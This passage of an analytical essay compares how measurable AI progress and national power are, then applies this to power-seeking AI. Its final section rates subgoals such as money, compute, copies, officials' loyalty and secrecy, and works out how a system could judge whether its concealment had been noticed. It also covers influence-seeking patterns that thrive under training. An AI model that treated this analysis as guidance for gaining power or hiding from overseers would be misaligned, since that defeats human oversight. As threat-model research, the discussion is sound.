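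The agents also ignored a strict limit on the paper's length, though a page count is about as measurable as a target can be and a program could have checked it quickly. A checkable target evidently doesn't help much if the agent no longer attends to the instruction.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model and software, GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models have appeared since. Blind review would remove one source of bias but add a lot of noise. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Expert judges of research, like the maintainers who rejected code their projects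 had in fact accepted, are much less reliable than Lean.

The experiment shows that a gap exists, but it covers only one date, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. METR's 2026 study of code offers a little evidence that it is, because the models' scores from maintainers had risen more slowly than their scores on automatic tests, though METR called this result shaky.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the case with larger numbers. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent success, estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google sees. He finds that the gap with OpenAI widened between June and October. But real work differs from benchmarks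 in many ways besides being harder to check. It involves unfamiliar systems and unwritten preferences, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so Naam's comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from checkability.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's own measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, models are still weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet the same summary says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year ago were clearly below it. These two statements are hard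 to reconcile, though a design can perhaps be competent without being one that METR would use. If the second is right, models are improving at open-ended work as well, and the gap between it and checkable work could still be growing only if they are improving even faster at the latter.

In a separate assessment that The Rundown AI describes, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The faster progress may not carry over to research with vaguer aims, where no one has measured progress nearly as well. That evidence is sparse partly because the work that is hardest for agents to learn is also the most expensive to grade.

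### Grading with rubrics

Developers can grade open-ended work by breaking a vague judgement into a list of specific questions, called a rubric, and having another model answer them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used such grades to train a model on medical and scientific questions.

A hypothetical rubric for advice to someone with chest pain gives five points for telling the person to get emergency help, three for asking about other symptoms, and two for using plain language. If a grading model decides that an answer meets the first and last criteria, the answer scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. The training software can use this score just as it would use the score for a maths answer. The advice is still harder to check than a sum, but the rubric gives the model being trained something better to learn from than a vague overall impression.

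Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics improved results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to about 30 per cent compared with training on a single overall mark from a grading model. This is good evidence against a fixed boundary between work that AI can and can't learn. It doesn't quite show that the advice was better for patients, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, written by doctors, so the model had learned to satisfy one set of criteria and then did well on another.

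How far this can go depends on whether models are better at judging work than at doing it. In the research experiment, AI reviewers recognised faults that the agents couldn't repair, which suggests that models sometimes are. A developer could try rewarding a model for producing papers that such a reviewer accepts. But Newsroom America also reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. A model trained on those scores might learn to write arguments that merely impress other models. DeepSeek kept neural graders out of its early training for much the same reason.

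The grader can improve as models do, so the present gap may not be permanent. But someone still has to decide what belongs in the rubric. For medical advice, doctors already agree on much of it. For a new research question, the people who could write the best rubric may be the ones who have already found the answer, as the researchers in the shadow experiment had. A rubric drawn from older papers would reward work that resembles them, and a model could meet every item without making anything that people now need, like the Soviet factories whose inspectors certified goods designed in the 1960s.

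## How well power can be measured

A government that ordered its officials to make the country more powerful would have to decide what to count to track their progress. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To apply this, an observer has to know what B would have done without A. If a small country drops a plan to buy missiles after a large neighbour objects, it may have feared the neighbour or run out of money. The online chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes Dahl's approach as almost impossible to use for countries.

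Researchers mostly measure a country's power by counting resources that ought to help it get its way. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, listed nine components of national power, including industrial capacity, population, national morale and the quality of diplomacy. Figures for population are much easier to find than figures for morale.

### An average of six shares

The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for 1816 to 2022, based on total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country's score is the unweighted average of its shares of the world total in these six categories.

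A country would score 1 only if it had all the world's people, soldiers, steel and so on. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to the *cow_nmc* manual page for the statistical software peacesciencer.

Here is how the index would compare two imaginary countries:

| Share of the world total | Larger country | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 2% |
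| Urban population | 16% | 3% |
| Iron and steel production | 10% | 6% |
| Energy consumption | 8% | 7% |
| Military personnel | 12% | 3% |
| Military spending | 6% | 15% |
| Average | 12% | 6% |

The larger country scores 0.12 and the smaller one 0.06. Researchers studying a dispute between two countries often turn the scores into a capability ratio, which is one country's score divided by the sum of both. The larger country's ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.67.

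But the smaller country spends ten times as much per soldier, and the index gives it no extra credit for a small, well-equipped army. The index also counts city dwellers twice, in both total and urban population. It gives steel the same weight as the whole military budget, which made more sense in 1900 than now. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, calls the choice and weighting of variables in such indexes essentially arbitrary. He thinks better weights would not solve the problem, because there is no common unit for comparing, say, a navy with a central bank, and a country can seldom convert one into the other.

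The figures can also be wrong. Version 3.0 of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million. When Correlates of War fixed this typing error, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Anyone who knew the country would have doubted the number of soldiers, but a score of 0.11 isn't obviously wrong on its own.

### Subtracting the costs

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley objected that the index, like gross domestic product (GDP), counts what a country has without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. This exaggerates the power of poor countries with large populations. In 1839 China had a far larger population than Britain and, by most estimates, a larger economy, but most of what it produced was used to keep its people alive, and it lost the First Opium War.

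Suppose the larger country in the table has 1.6 billion people who each produce $2,500 a year, for a total of $4 trillion. The smaller one has 160 million people who each produce $20,000, for a total of $3.2 trillion. If keeping a person alive costs $1,500 a year, the larger country has $1.6 trillion left over and the smaller one has $2.96 trillion. The smaller country therefore has almost twice as much to spend on getting its way, even though its index score is half as high.

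Nobody has figures for these costs across two centuries, so Beckley used a proxy, multiplying GDP by GDP per head. In the example, this gives 4 × 2.5 = 10 for the larger country and 3.2 × 20 = 64 for the smaller one. The smaller country still leads, as it did with the subtraction, but its score is now more than six times the larger country's. The proxy is therefore safer for ranking countries than for judging how far apart they are.

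Beckley found that his measure of net resources predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes better than gross measures did. He concluded that the American lead over China was much larger than most people assumed, but CINC has put China ahead of the United States since the 1990s. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* also uses net resources and agrees that the United States will stay ahead, but it finds China a far more powerful competitor than any the Americans faced in the twentieth century. The leaders of either country would want to know which of these assessments is right, and they can't settle that by choosing a measure.

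Net measures also reproduce the faults in the figures they use. Kitchen points out that Nigeria's official GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014, when its statisticians updated their method. Beckley's proxy uses GDP twice, so this revision alone would have multiplied Nigeria's measured power by 1.89 × 1.89, or about 3.6. Military spending has a different fault, because it rises when a shipyard runs over budget, veterans' pensions cost more or officials steal from a contract, none of which makes the armed forces stronger.

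### Predicting who wins a dispute

One way to judge a measure of power is to see whether it predicts who gets their way. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested the capability ratio on militarised disputes, in which one country threatens or uses force against another. A useful measure should predict outcomes much better than a guess based only on how often past disputes ended in a win for either side or a stalemate, but they found the ratio "barely better than random guessing".

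They then used machine learning to build a different measure from the same data. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations score forecasts how a dispute between two particular countries would end. A learning program can find patterns that a fixed average hides, such as extra soldiers helping only a country that can also equip them. The new score improved on guessing about ten times as much as the ratio did.

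Ten times a very small improvement may still be modest. If the ratio removed 1 per cent of the error in the guesses, the new score would remove only about 10 per cent. Even so, the choice of measure affected what researchers concluded. When Carroll and Kenkel replaced the standard measure with their score in 18 earlier analyses that had used it as a control, the results usually fitted the data better. They also repeated a 2008 analysis by Reed and colleagues and concluded instead that conflict is always most likely when the country that benefits least from the existing arrangement is much stronger than the other.

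Resources could decide most conflicts of interest between countries even though the ratio has a poor record in open disputes. A country with no hope of winning will often give way before there is anything a researcher would record as a dispute. The recorded cases therefore probably overrepresent those in which the two sides disagreed about who was stronger, or in which the weaker side cared much more.

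### Counting the dead in Vietnam

The United States had many times the resources of North Vietnam. Its commanders were fighting a war with no front line, so they looked for other signs of progress. General William Westmoreland, who led American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the communists could replace them. Counting bodies made sense under this plan. If the communists could recruit 10,000 soldiers a month and were losing 12,000, their army would shrink by 2,000 a month.

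In Vietnam, the Americans could count only the enemy's losses, and not very well. The leaders in Hanoi decided how many replacements to send south, and their forces could often avoid battle when losses grew too heavy. American officers also had reason to report high numbers, because their superiors judged them partly by the count, and it was easy to record a dead villager as a guerrilla. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. In *The War Managers* (1977), he reported that 61 per cent of respondents thought the counts were often inflated, and only 2 per cent thought they were a valid measure of progress.

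A more careful effort, the Hamlet Evaluation System, began in 1967. American advisers assessed thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets every month, and each got a grade from A (most secure) to E (least secure), with a separate letter for those the communists controlled. This made the countryside legible in James Scott's sense. In a revised version, used from 1970, advisers answered 169 questions about matters such as guerrilla attacks and whether local officials were doing their jobs. A computer turned the answers into a grade using a formula the advisers didn't have, which made it harder for them to aim for a particular result.

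By the early 1970s, the Hamlet Evaluation System placed more than nine-tenths of South Vietnam's population in relatively secure hamlets. In 1975 the North Vietnamese army conquered the country with tanks and artillery. The grades may have been roughly right about guerrillas in the villages, where the communists had suffered heavy losses. But grading hamlets could not establish whether the South Vietnamese army would hold without American air power, or how long Congress would keep paying for the war.

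### What the hamlet scores showed decades later

Military planners also used the grades to help choose bombing targets. This made it hard to tell whether the bombing worked, because aircraft were more likely to hit hamlets that were already insecure. Bombed hamlets would have looked worse than others even if the bombs had helped.

In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin got around the problem by comparing hamlets that were practically the same but had received different security grades. The computer had calculated a score with decimals, from 1 for the least secure hamlets to 5 for the most secure, and then rounded it to a whole grade, so a hamlet scoring 2.49 became a 2 and one scoring 2.51 became a 3. The planners saw only the rounded grades and were more likely to bomb the hamlet with the lower grade. Dell and Querubin rebuilt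 the hamlets' unrounded scores from the original answers and formula, then compared those just below a rounding threshold with those just above it.

Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government, and reduced villagers' part in non-communist civic life. Strictly, these findings apply only to hamlets near a threshold, and they don't show what bombing did to supply lines or to North Vietnam.

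Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side the US Marines put more effort into winning villagers' support, while on the other the army relied more on firepower. Insurgents attacked more often on the army's side, and people there thought worse of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is less reliable, because the two regions may have differed in other ways.

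The answers and the formula that Dell and Querubin used already existed during the war. Planners could see from a grade where the government was weak, but to work out what would strengthen it, they needed a comparison that nobody had thought to make. The system therefore served one use of a target, showing the state of the villages, much better than the other, showing the effect of the planners' own actions.

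### Coups and what soldiers expect

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the outcome of a coup usually depends on what officers expect each other to do, rather than on how many tanks each side has. Most officers care less about which side wins than about being on the winning side and not having to fight their fellow soldiers. Each therefore tries to guess what the others will do, and a coup succeeds when enough of them expect it to.

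Suppose an officer who joins a successful coup gains 2, and one who joins a failed coup loses 6 because he goes to prison. An officer who stays loyal loses 2 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth 2p − 6(1 − p), or 8p − 6, and staying loyal is worth −2p. Joining is better when p is above 0.6. A convincing radio announcement that raises every officer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 can therefore lead the whole army to join, even though neither side has gained any weapons.

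This is why plotters so often try to seize the broadcasting station. Singh did much of his research in Ghana, where he interviewed people who had taken part in coups. On 31 December 1981 Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer, overthrew the elected government there with a group of soldiers too small to beat the whole army in battle, and announced the coup on the radio.

The men who tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. On paper they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But they handled the publicity badly. Their nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, appeared at a televised press conference with shaking hands, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying them from the top of a tank. Commanders waited to see what the others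 would do, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Singh also assembled data on coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. Those led by generals succeeded about two-thirds of the time, while those led by lower-ranking officers or ordinary soldiers succeeded much less often. He argues that generals do better because they can shape what everyone else expects, for instance by calling a meeting of commanders and presenting the coup as settled. The figures would look much the same if generals simply controlled more troops. His case studies are stronger evidence because they include Moscow, where the side with the troops lost.

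### Support that people only pretend to give

Rulers also depend on what ordinary people will put up with, which is hard to judge. The economist Timur Kuran explained why in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, and later in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. People who dislike a government may praise it in public because they fear punishment, a behavior Kuran calls preference falsification. Each of them has a threshold, the share of the population that must already openly oppose the government before that person will join.

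Kuran's example is a society of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person at 0 protests whatever anyone else does, so open opposition is 10 per cent. Nobody else will join at that level, and the government looks safe. If one bad encounter with the police lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, that person joins and opposition reaches 20 per cent. This brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer counting protesters the day before would have found one, whether or not the protest was about to spread.

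The people involved can be as surprised as the government. Kuran cites a survey that asked East Germans, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The true share who expected it may have been even lower, since people tend to remember having expected what happened.

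Kuran's theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance. But researchers have had some success in measuring private opinion. In a list experiment, half the respondents see the names of three politicians and say only how many they support. The other half see the president's name as well. If the averages are 1.1 and 1.9, the difference suggests that 80 per cent support the president, and no individual has had to state their view of him. Timothy Frye and colleagues, in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), used this method in Russia in early 2015 and put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, within ten points of the answer to a direct question. Falsified support is therefore not always large, and a survey can sometimes detect it. Thresholds are harder to measure, because they depend on what people would do if their neighbours began to protest, and people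 may not know that about themselves.

### Resources and control

Officials can count resources such as tanks, money and steel fairly well, apart from errors and lies, but they usually have to infer control, which means that other people do what one wants. Kitchen warns against confusing the two. He compares a resource to a bottle of whiskey, which can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and whose effect depends on the drinker and the company.

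Kitchen also warns against the opposite mistake of treating power as the same thing as success. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it didn't get what it wanted. He sees power as closer to a probability of winning, and the result of one contest is little evidence of a probability. Suppose a country is equally likely to be one that wins 70 per cent of such wars or one that wins 50 per cent. If it then loses one, the chance that its win rate is 70 per cent falls only from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. Governments seldom fight enough similar wars to learn much more.

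In ordinary times, a ruler can measure some aspects of control, such as how much tax people pay and how many conscripts turn up. These figures show whether people obey routine orders when everybody expects the regime to last. They don't show whether soldiers would fire on a crowd, because even an army that has obeyed every order for thirty years may never have been ordered to do so.

Kitchen suggests simulating such contests, for example in war games where people play each side and have to respond to one another. This can reveal assumptions that an index hides, such as how much the weaker side is willing to suffer. But an officer playing a game has no reason to fear prison for backing the wrong side, and Singh thinks this fear decides real coups.

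A real test of power is more informative, but it is also riskier than the decisive tests of Soviet engineers. People who see others disobey and get away with it become more likely to disobey themselves, whereas a failed rocket launch doesn't make the next rocket less likely to fly. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that the people were behind him. Part of the crowd began to jeer on live state television. He fled the next day, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day.

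## Which steps towards power would give clear feedback

An AI system that sought power would have the same difficulty as a government, because it is easier to count resources than to measure control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why a system might seek power, which it defines roughly as whatever helps many different agents achieve many different aims. More money or computing capacity gives a system more options, and one of them is likely to serve its aim, whatever that is. A system that makes plans and understands this therefore has a reason to seek power. This argument is known as instrumental convergence.

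In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. But he doesn't think that a system seeking power would necessarily get it. He describes the limits on each resource it might want. Computer chip factories, for example, cost billions of dollars, and some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments. He also says that a system trying to improve itself may need trial and error, and may have to wait for results from the real world.

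### Nine subgoals

The ratings below are rough judgements of how easily a system could tell, in ordinary cases, whether it was gaining each resource. They cover most of Carlsmith's categories, which he doesn't rate this way himself, and add a few from the study of coups and governments.

| Subgoal | Countable? | How soon does the result appear? | Can others falsify the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
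| Money | Yes | At once for a payment, years for an investment | Yes, with false accounts, though a completed payment is hard to fake |
| Computing capacity | Yes | Almost at once | Not easily, because a program either runs or doesn't |
| Number of copies | Yes | Almost at once | Sometimes, if someone has altered a copy without stopping it |
| Weapons and territory | Mostly | Soon for possession, only in a conflict for their value | Yes, by reporting weapons that don't work |
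| Public support | Partly | Days for a survey, but only in a crisis for willingness to act | Yes, by hiding private opinions |
| Officials' loyalty | Hardly | When obeying becomes dangerous | Yes, by pretending to be loyal |
| Secrecy | No | At once if it fails openly, otherwise perhaps never | Yes, by pretending not to have noticed |
| Rivals' responses | Partly | Days to years | Yes, by bluffing |
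| Lasting control | No | Years or decades | Yes, by obeying until a better moment to resist |

Money, computing capacity and copies are close to the targets in the Soviet steel plan, because an outsider could count them. Most of the other subgoals depend on people who can choose what to reveal and may have good reason to mislead whoever is trying to gain power over them.

Secrecy is especially hard to measure because people who notice something may not react openly. Suppose a system estimates a 50 per cent chance that someone has noticed what it is doing, and that anyone who had noticed would react openly within a month 40 per cent of the time. A month without a reaction is the intended result, but it is weak evidence of success because it raises the chance that nobody has noticed only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63 per cent.

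The subgoals also conflict with each other. Other people can count money and computing capacity too, and Carlsmith points out that manufacturing and technological development may need equipment that is hard to hide. A system making rapid progress on its most measurable subgoals could therefore be losing its secrecy without detecting the loss.

How much this matters depends on whether the countable subgoals can replace the others. If a system needs both computing capacity and loyal officials, extra computing capacity won't make up for a lack of loyal officials. But Carlsmith expects automated factories, laboratories and weapons to be easier for an AI system to control than ones that need human workers. Automation could therefore turn part of the problem of loyalty, which is very hard to measure, into one of whether machines carry out instructions, which is easier to test.

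Researchers could use historical cases to check how often governments and movements that gained a lot of money or weapons also gained control that lasted through a later crisis. The capability ratio has predicted disputes between countries poorly, which suggests that the link between resources and lasting control is weak, but those countries all depended on human soldiers and officials.

### The case that machine learning favours measurable goals

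*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to expect AI systems to be good at the countable subgoals. Christiano imagines trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Someone could try many approaches and keep the ones that worked. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Trial and error can't do this, because the result would take years to appear and people might still disagree about it.

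People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the successful ones. His argument resembles the verifier's law, which Wei proposed six years later, but Christiano worried more about the consequences. He describes companies that raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces that reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.

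On this argument, a system could get better at making money much as models have got better at programming. It could also use success at one countable subgoal to pursue another. Suppose it spends its earnings on computing capacity, uses that capacity to earn more, and increases its resources by 10 per cent a month. After two years it would have almost ten times what it started with (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). It would also have had 24 chances to check whether its approach was working, while a general may get only one chance to find out whether his officers are loyal.

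*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post by someone who doubts that Christiano's scenario is likely enough to worry about, separates two claims in Christiano's argument. The first is that measurable goals are easier for everyone to pursue. The second is that the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and human institutions. Christiano's argument needs the second claim, but the uneven record of AI agents on checkable and open-ended work only partly supports it.

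### Wealth on paper

However, one of Christiano's own examples is a step towards power that is hard to measure. He contrasts increasing one's effective control over resources with increasing one's wealth on paper, which is easy to measure. In his scenario, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but they end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

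He uses the contrast to explain how people could lose control, but it should also apply to an AI system. A system trained to increase an account's balance might become extremely good at that and still lose access to the money when a court froze the account. If machine learning favours what is easy to measure, it should produce systems that are better at appearing powerful than at gaining power.

Delegation would make this worse. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, notes that people who tamper with measurements in human institutions tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police's system of crime statistics. He thought AI systems might be harder to catch because people understand less about how they work. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that AI systems are easier to interpret than individual humans, though perhaps not easier than whole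 institutions. Either way, an AI system that gave orders to other AI systems could not assume that their reports were true.

The second part of Christiano's post describes a way to gain power without measuring it. Training produces many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. Some of these patterns might seek influence, and they would score well too, because good work is a sensible way to gain influence while people are watching. Patterns that expand their influence tend to become more common unless something suppresses them. They can spread this way without a plan or any measure of how much influence is left to gain. The claim about command barely applies to this process, since no central authority has to judge progress.

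Christiano thinks this could end with leaders who have authority in name only. A military commander whose forces depended on automated systems might give an order and find that nothing happened. Until then, the commander would have had no clear sign of having lost control.

Clarke's historical example is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the others were getting them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. A chief could count his guns and goods, and these counts would have looked encouraging while the Māori as a whole were losing control of their future. The British also didn't need a good measure of their control to gain more of it.

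So an AI system might gain power that neither it nor anyone else had measured. Researchers could test how likely this is by training systems on ordinary work in a closed simulation where influence only sometimes helps. Christiano's argument would be stronger if systems kept acquiring influence even when it no longer improved their scores.

### Whether skill helps with long plans

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields. But they expect its advantage to be largest in work that can be judged on its own merits soon after it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. They expect extra intelligence to help much less with the strategy of a company or a country, which may take many years to judge.

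Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks. A powerful computer model forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does. A few weeks ahead, it does little better than the average for the time of year, and more computing power hardly helps. They think the same is true of long-term plans that depend on how large numbers of people will behave.

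They add that people would have AI too. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They think the second firm would have little advantage. If progress on the countable steps towards power is easy to check, people could give the same kind of work to AI systems with only short-term goals and judge the results themselves. The system seeking power would gain an advantage only if it was better at the parts that are hard to check, or if its opponents were slow to use AI.

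Barak and Edelman support their view with data from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average for Swedish men, and doctors about 1.2 above. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the best 0.1 per cent.

In the same data, executives of larger companies had higher scores. Executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, less than half the figure for the largest companies. This could mean that ability helps people run large organisations, or just that large companies prefer to hire people who seem clever. The data also cover only differences between people, so they don't show how much a far more capable planner could achieve.

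Weather may also be a misleading comparison, because temperatures stay within a limited range while wealth and technology can keep growing. Suppose one investor earns 5 per cent a year on average and another earns 6 per cent. Nobody could predict which would do better next year, but after a century of steady growth the first would have about 131 times the original sum and the second about 339 times. Bad luck could still put the better investor behind, but a small advantage in skill can matter a great deal over a long period, even when the long-term future is unpredictable.

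Power in Carlsmith's sense also makes prediction less important. A company that can't predict next year's demand can keep some cash in reserve, which will be useful in most possible futures. A system gathering money and computing capacity would be doing much the same. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against intricate plans where each move depends on correctly guessing several later ones.

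### Learning from a distant result

In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That claim is out of date, because developers have since used reinforcement learning to train leading models in mathematics and programming.

Their mathematical point about distant results still stands. Suppose a system has to take a series of steps, gets a result only at the end, and has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a dead end at each step. It will finish a 10-step task about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), but a 100-step task only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). It would need around 170 attempts on average to succeed once at the longer task, and would learn little from the failures about which step had gone wrong.

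Checks along the way help a great deal. If the system can test its work after every ten steps and repeat only the last ten when they fail, each stage takes about 1.7 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 17 ten-step attempts. This is the best argument that measurable subgoals matter to a system seeking power, and it doesn't depend on rewards or punishments.

The calculation assumes that each check detects every dead end and that the system can then go back. Barak and Edelman point out that chess programs can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do this in the real world. A program can recompile its code after a mistake, but it can't make an official forget a plot they have discovered.

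### What forecasting results can and can't show

Forecasting contests partly test whether AI is weak at judging uncertain events. Metaculus, a forecasting site, pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time.

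The professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

ForecastBench, another comparison, gives a similar result. It generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices, where looking up a lot of figures helps. Others come from prediction markets and often need judgement about one-off events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions. But the Institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later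 questions.

These results count against the idea that AI can do well only when somebody can check its answer immediately. They are weaker evidence against Barak and Edelman, because the Metaculus questions resolved within months and a bid for lasting control could take decades. Their theory would also predict a tie if bots and people had both become about as accurate as the events allowed. In that case, bots should stop improving at roughly the level of the best people. If bots instead move clearly ahead over the next few seasons, that would mean people hadn't reached the limit.

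A better test would have the same forecasters predict events one month, one year and five years away. The results would support Barak and Edelman if, for example, the average error of strong forecasters was half that of weak ones at one month but almost the same at five years. If the strong forecasters kept most of their advantage, that would be evidence against Barak and Edelman. Even then, forecasting is only part of strategy, because a forecaster can't change what happens or respond when a rival does something unexpected.

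### Copies that share one aim

Soviet planners needed targets partly because managers wanted things that the planners didn't. Copies of one AI system might all want the same thing. If they did, a central copy could tell thousands of others what to do without rewarding them, so it wouldn't need targets as incentives.

Shared aims would remove much of what went wrong in the Soviet economy. A bootmaker who wanted good boots as much as the planner did would divide the day sensibly without a bonus. A factory director who shared the planners' aims would have no reason to report unfinished tanks as finished. Carlsmith thinks copies may also be able to coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of people. If he is right, copies could succeed under command at work where Soviet factories failed.

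Even if the copies giving and receiving an order all had the same aim, they would still need information to carry it out well. For example, if they were trying to win over an official and none of them could tell whether the official was loyal, they could all honestly report the same mistake.

Copies are especially likely to make the same mistake, because they learned from the same training. Averaging many people's guesses works well when their errors are independent and partly cancel out. If each guess has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n guesses has a typical error of:

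σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose a thousand copies each estimate how many of a hundred officials would obey a dangerous order, and each is typically wrong by 10. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be wrong by about 0.3. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the average would typically be wrong by about 9.5, hardly better than one copy's estimate.

The Metaculus results also show that adding forecasters doesn't always help. Ben Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots almost matched them. The bots were different systems of very uneven quality, so the result is better evidence about weak team members than about identical copies. It is still a reason not to judge what copies can achieve by their number.

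Copies could do much better if they saw different things. A thousand copies working in different places could each report what was happening there, and the central copy could trust their reports more than a Soviet minister could trust his managers'. This would make the copies' own work far easier to track. The reports would be less help in judging rivals and officials, who could mislead all the copies in the same way.

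Identical copies might not share an aim. Two copies of a chess program have the same code, but they have opposite goals when they play each other, because each tries to win for its own side. A copy trained to complete its own task might likewise neglect or damage another copy's work. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a system's objectives stay the same in all circumstances, and copies doing different work for months would meet very different ones.

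Researchers could test much of this with harmless work, such as running a simulated company. They could reward some teams of copies for the company's overall result, and other teams for each copy's own part. Half the teams of each kind would get regular, accurate figures on the company's performance, and the rest would get none until the end. If targets matter only as incentives, the teams with a shared reward should do equally well with or without the figures. If those teams do much worse without them, information matters even when the workers all want the same thing.

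### Practising on smaller tasks

A system might not need feedback on a whole attempt to gain power if it could practise the parts. Persuading one person or managing one project produces results much sooner than governing a country. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of blocks and ramps, because this helped them win.

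The agents had learned to seek a simple form of power without anyone measuring it. But the game gave them a clear result each time and then restarted. Officers in a coup, unlike the blocks in the game, can change sides, and they watch what everyone else does. A system that had practised on people with no reason to resist it might also do badly against people who knew what it was trying to do.

Developers could measure how well practice carries over by training models on simulated projects that last a few days and then testing them on projects that last a year. They would have to keep the long projects out of training and include opponents who adapt. If models that improved on the short projects improved nearly as much on the long ones, a lack of feedback on long plans would be a smaller obstacle than it seems.

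General skill might carry over even without practice, as it did with translation and may have done with forecasting. In 2025, de Neufville believed that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he explains why he no longer does. He had doubted that models could produce original insights, and changed his mind partly because they can now solve important open problems in mathematics. He has a commercial interest in the question because he works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the contest results support him.

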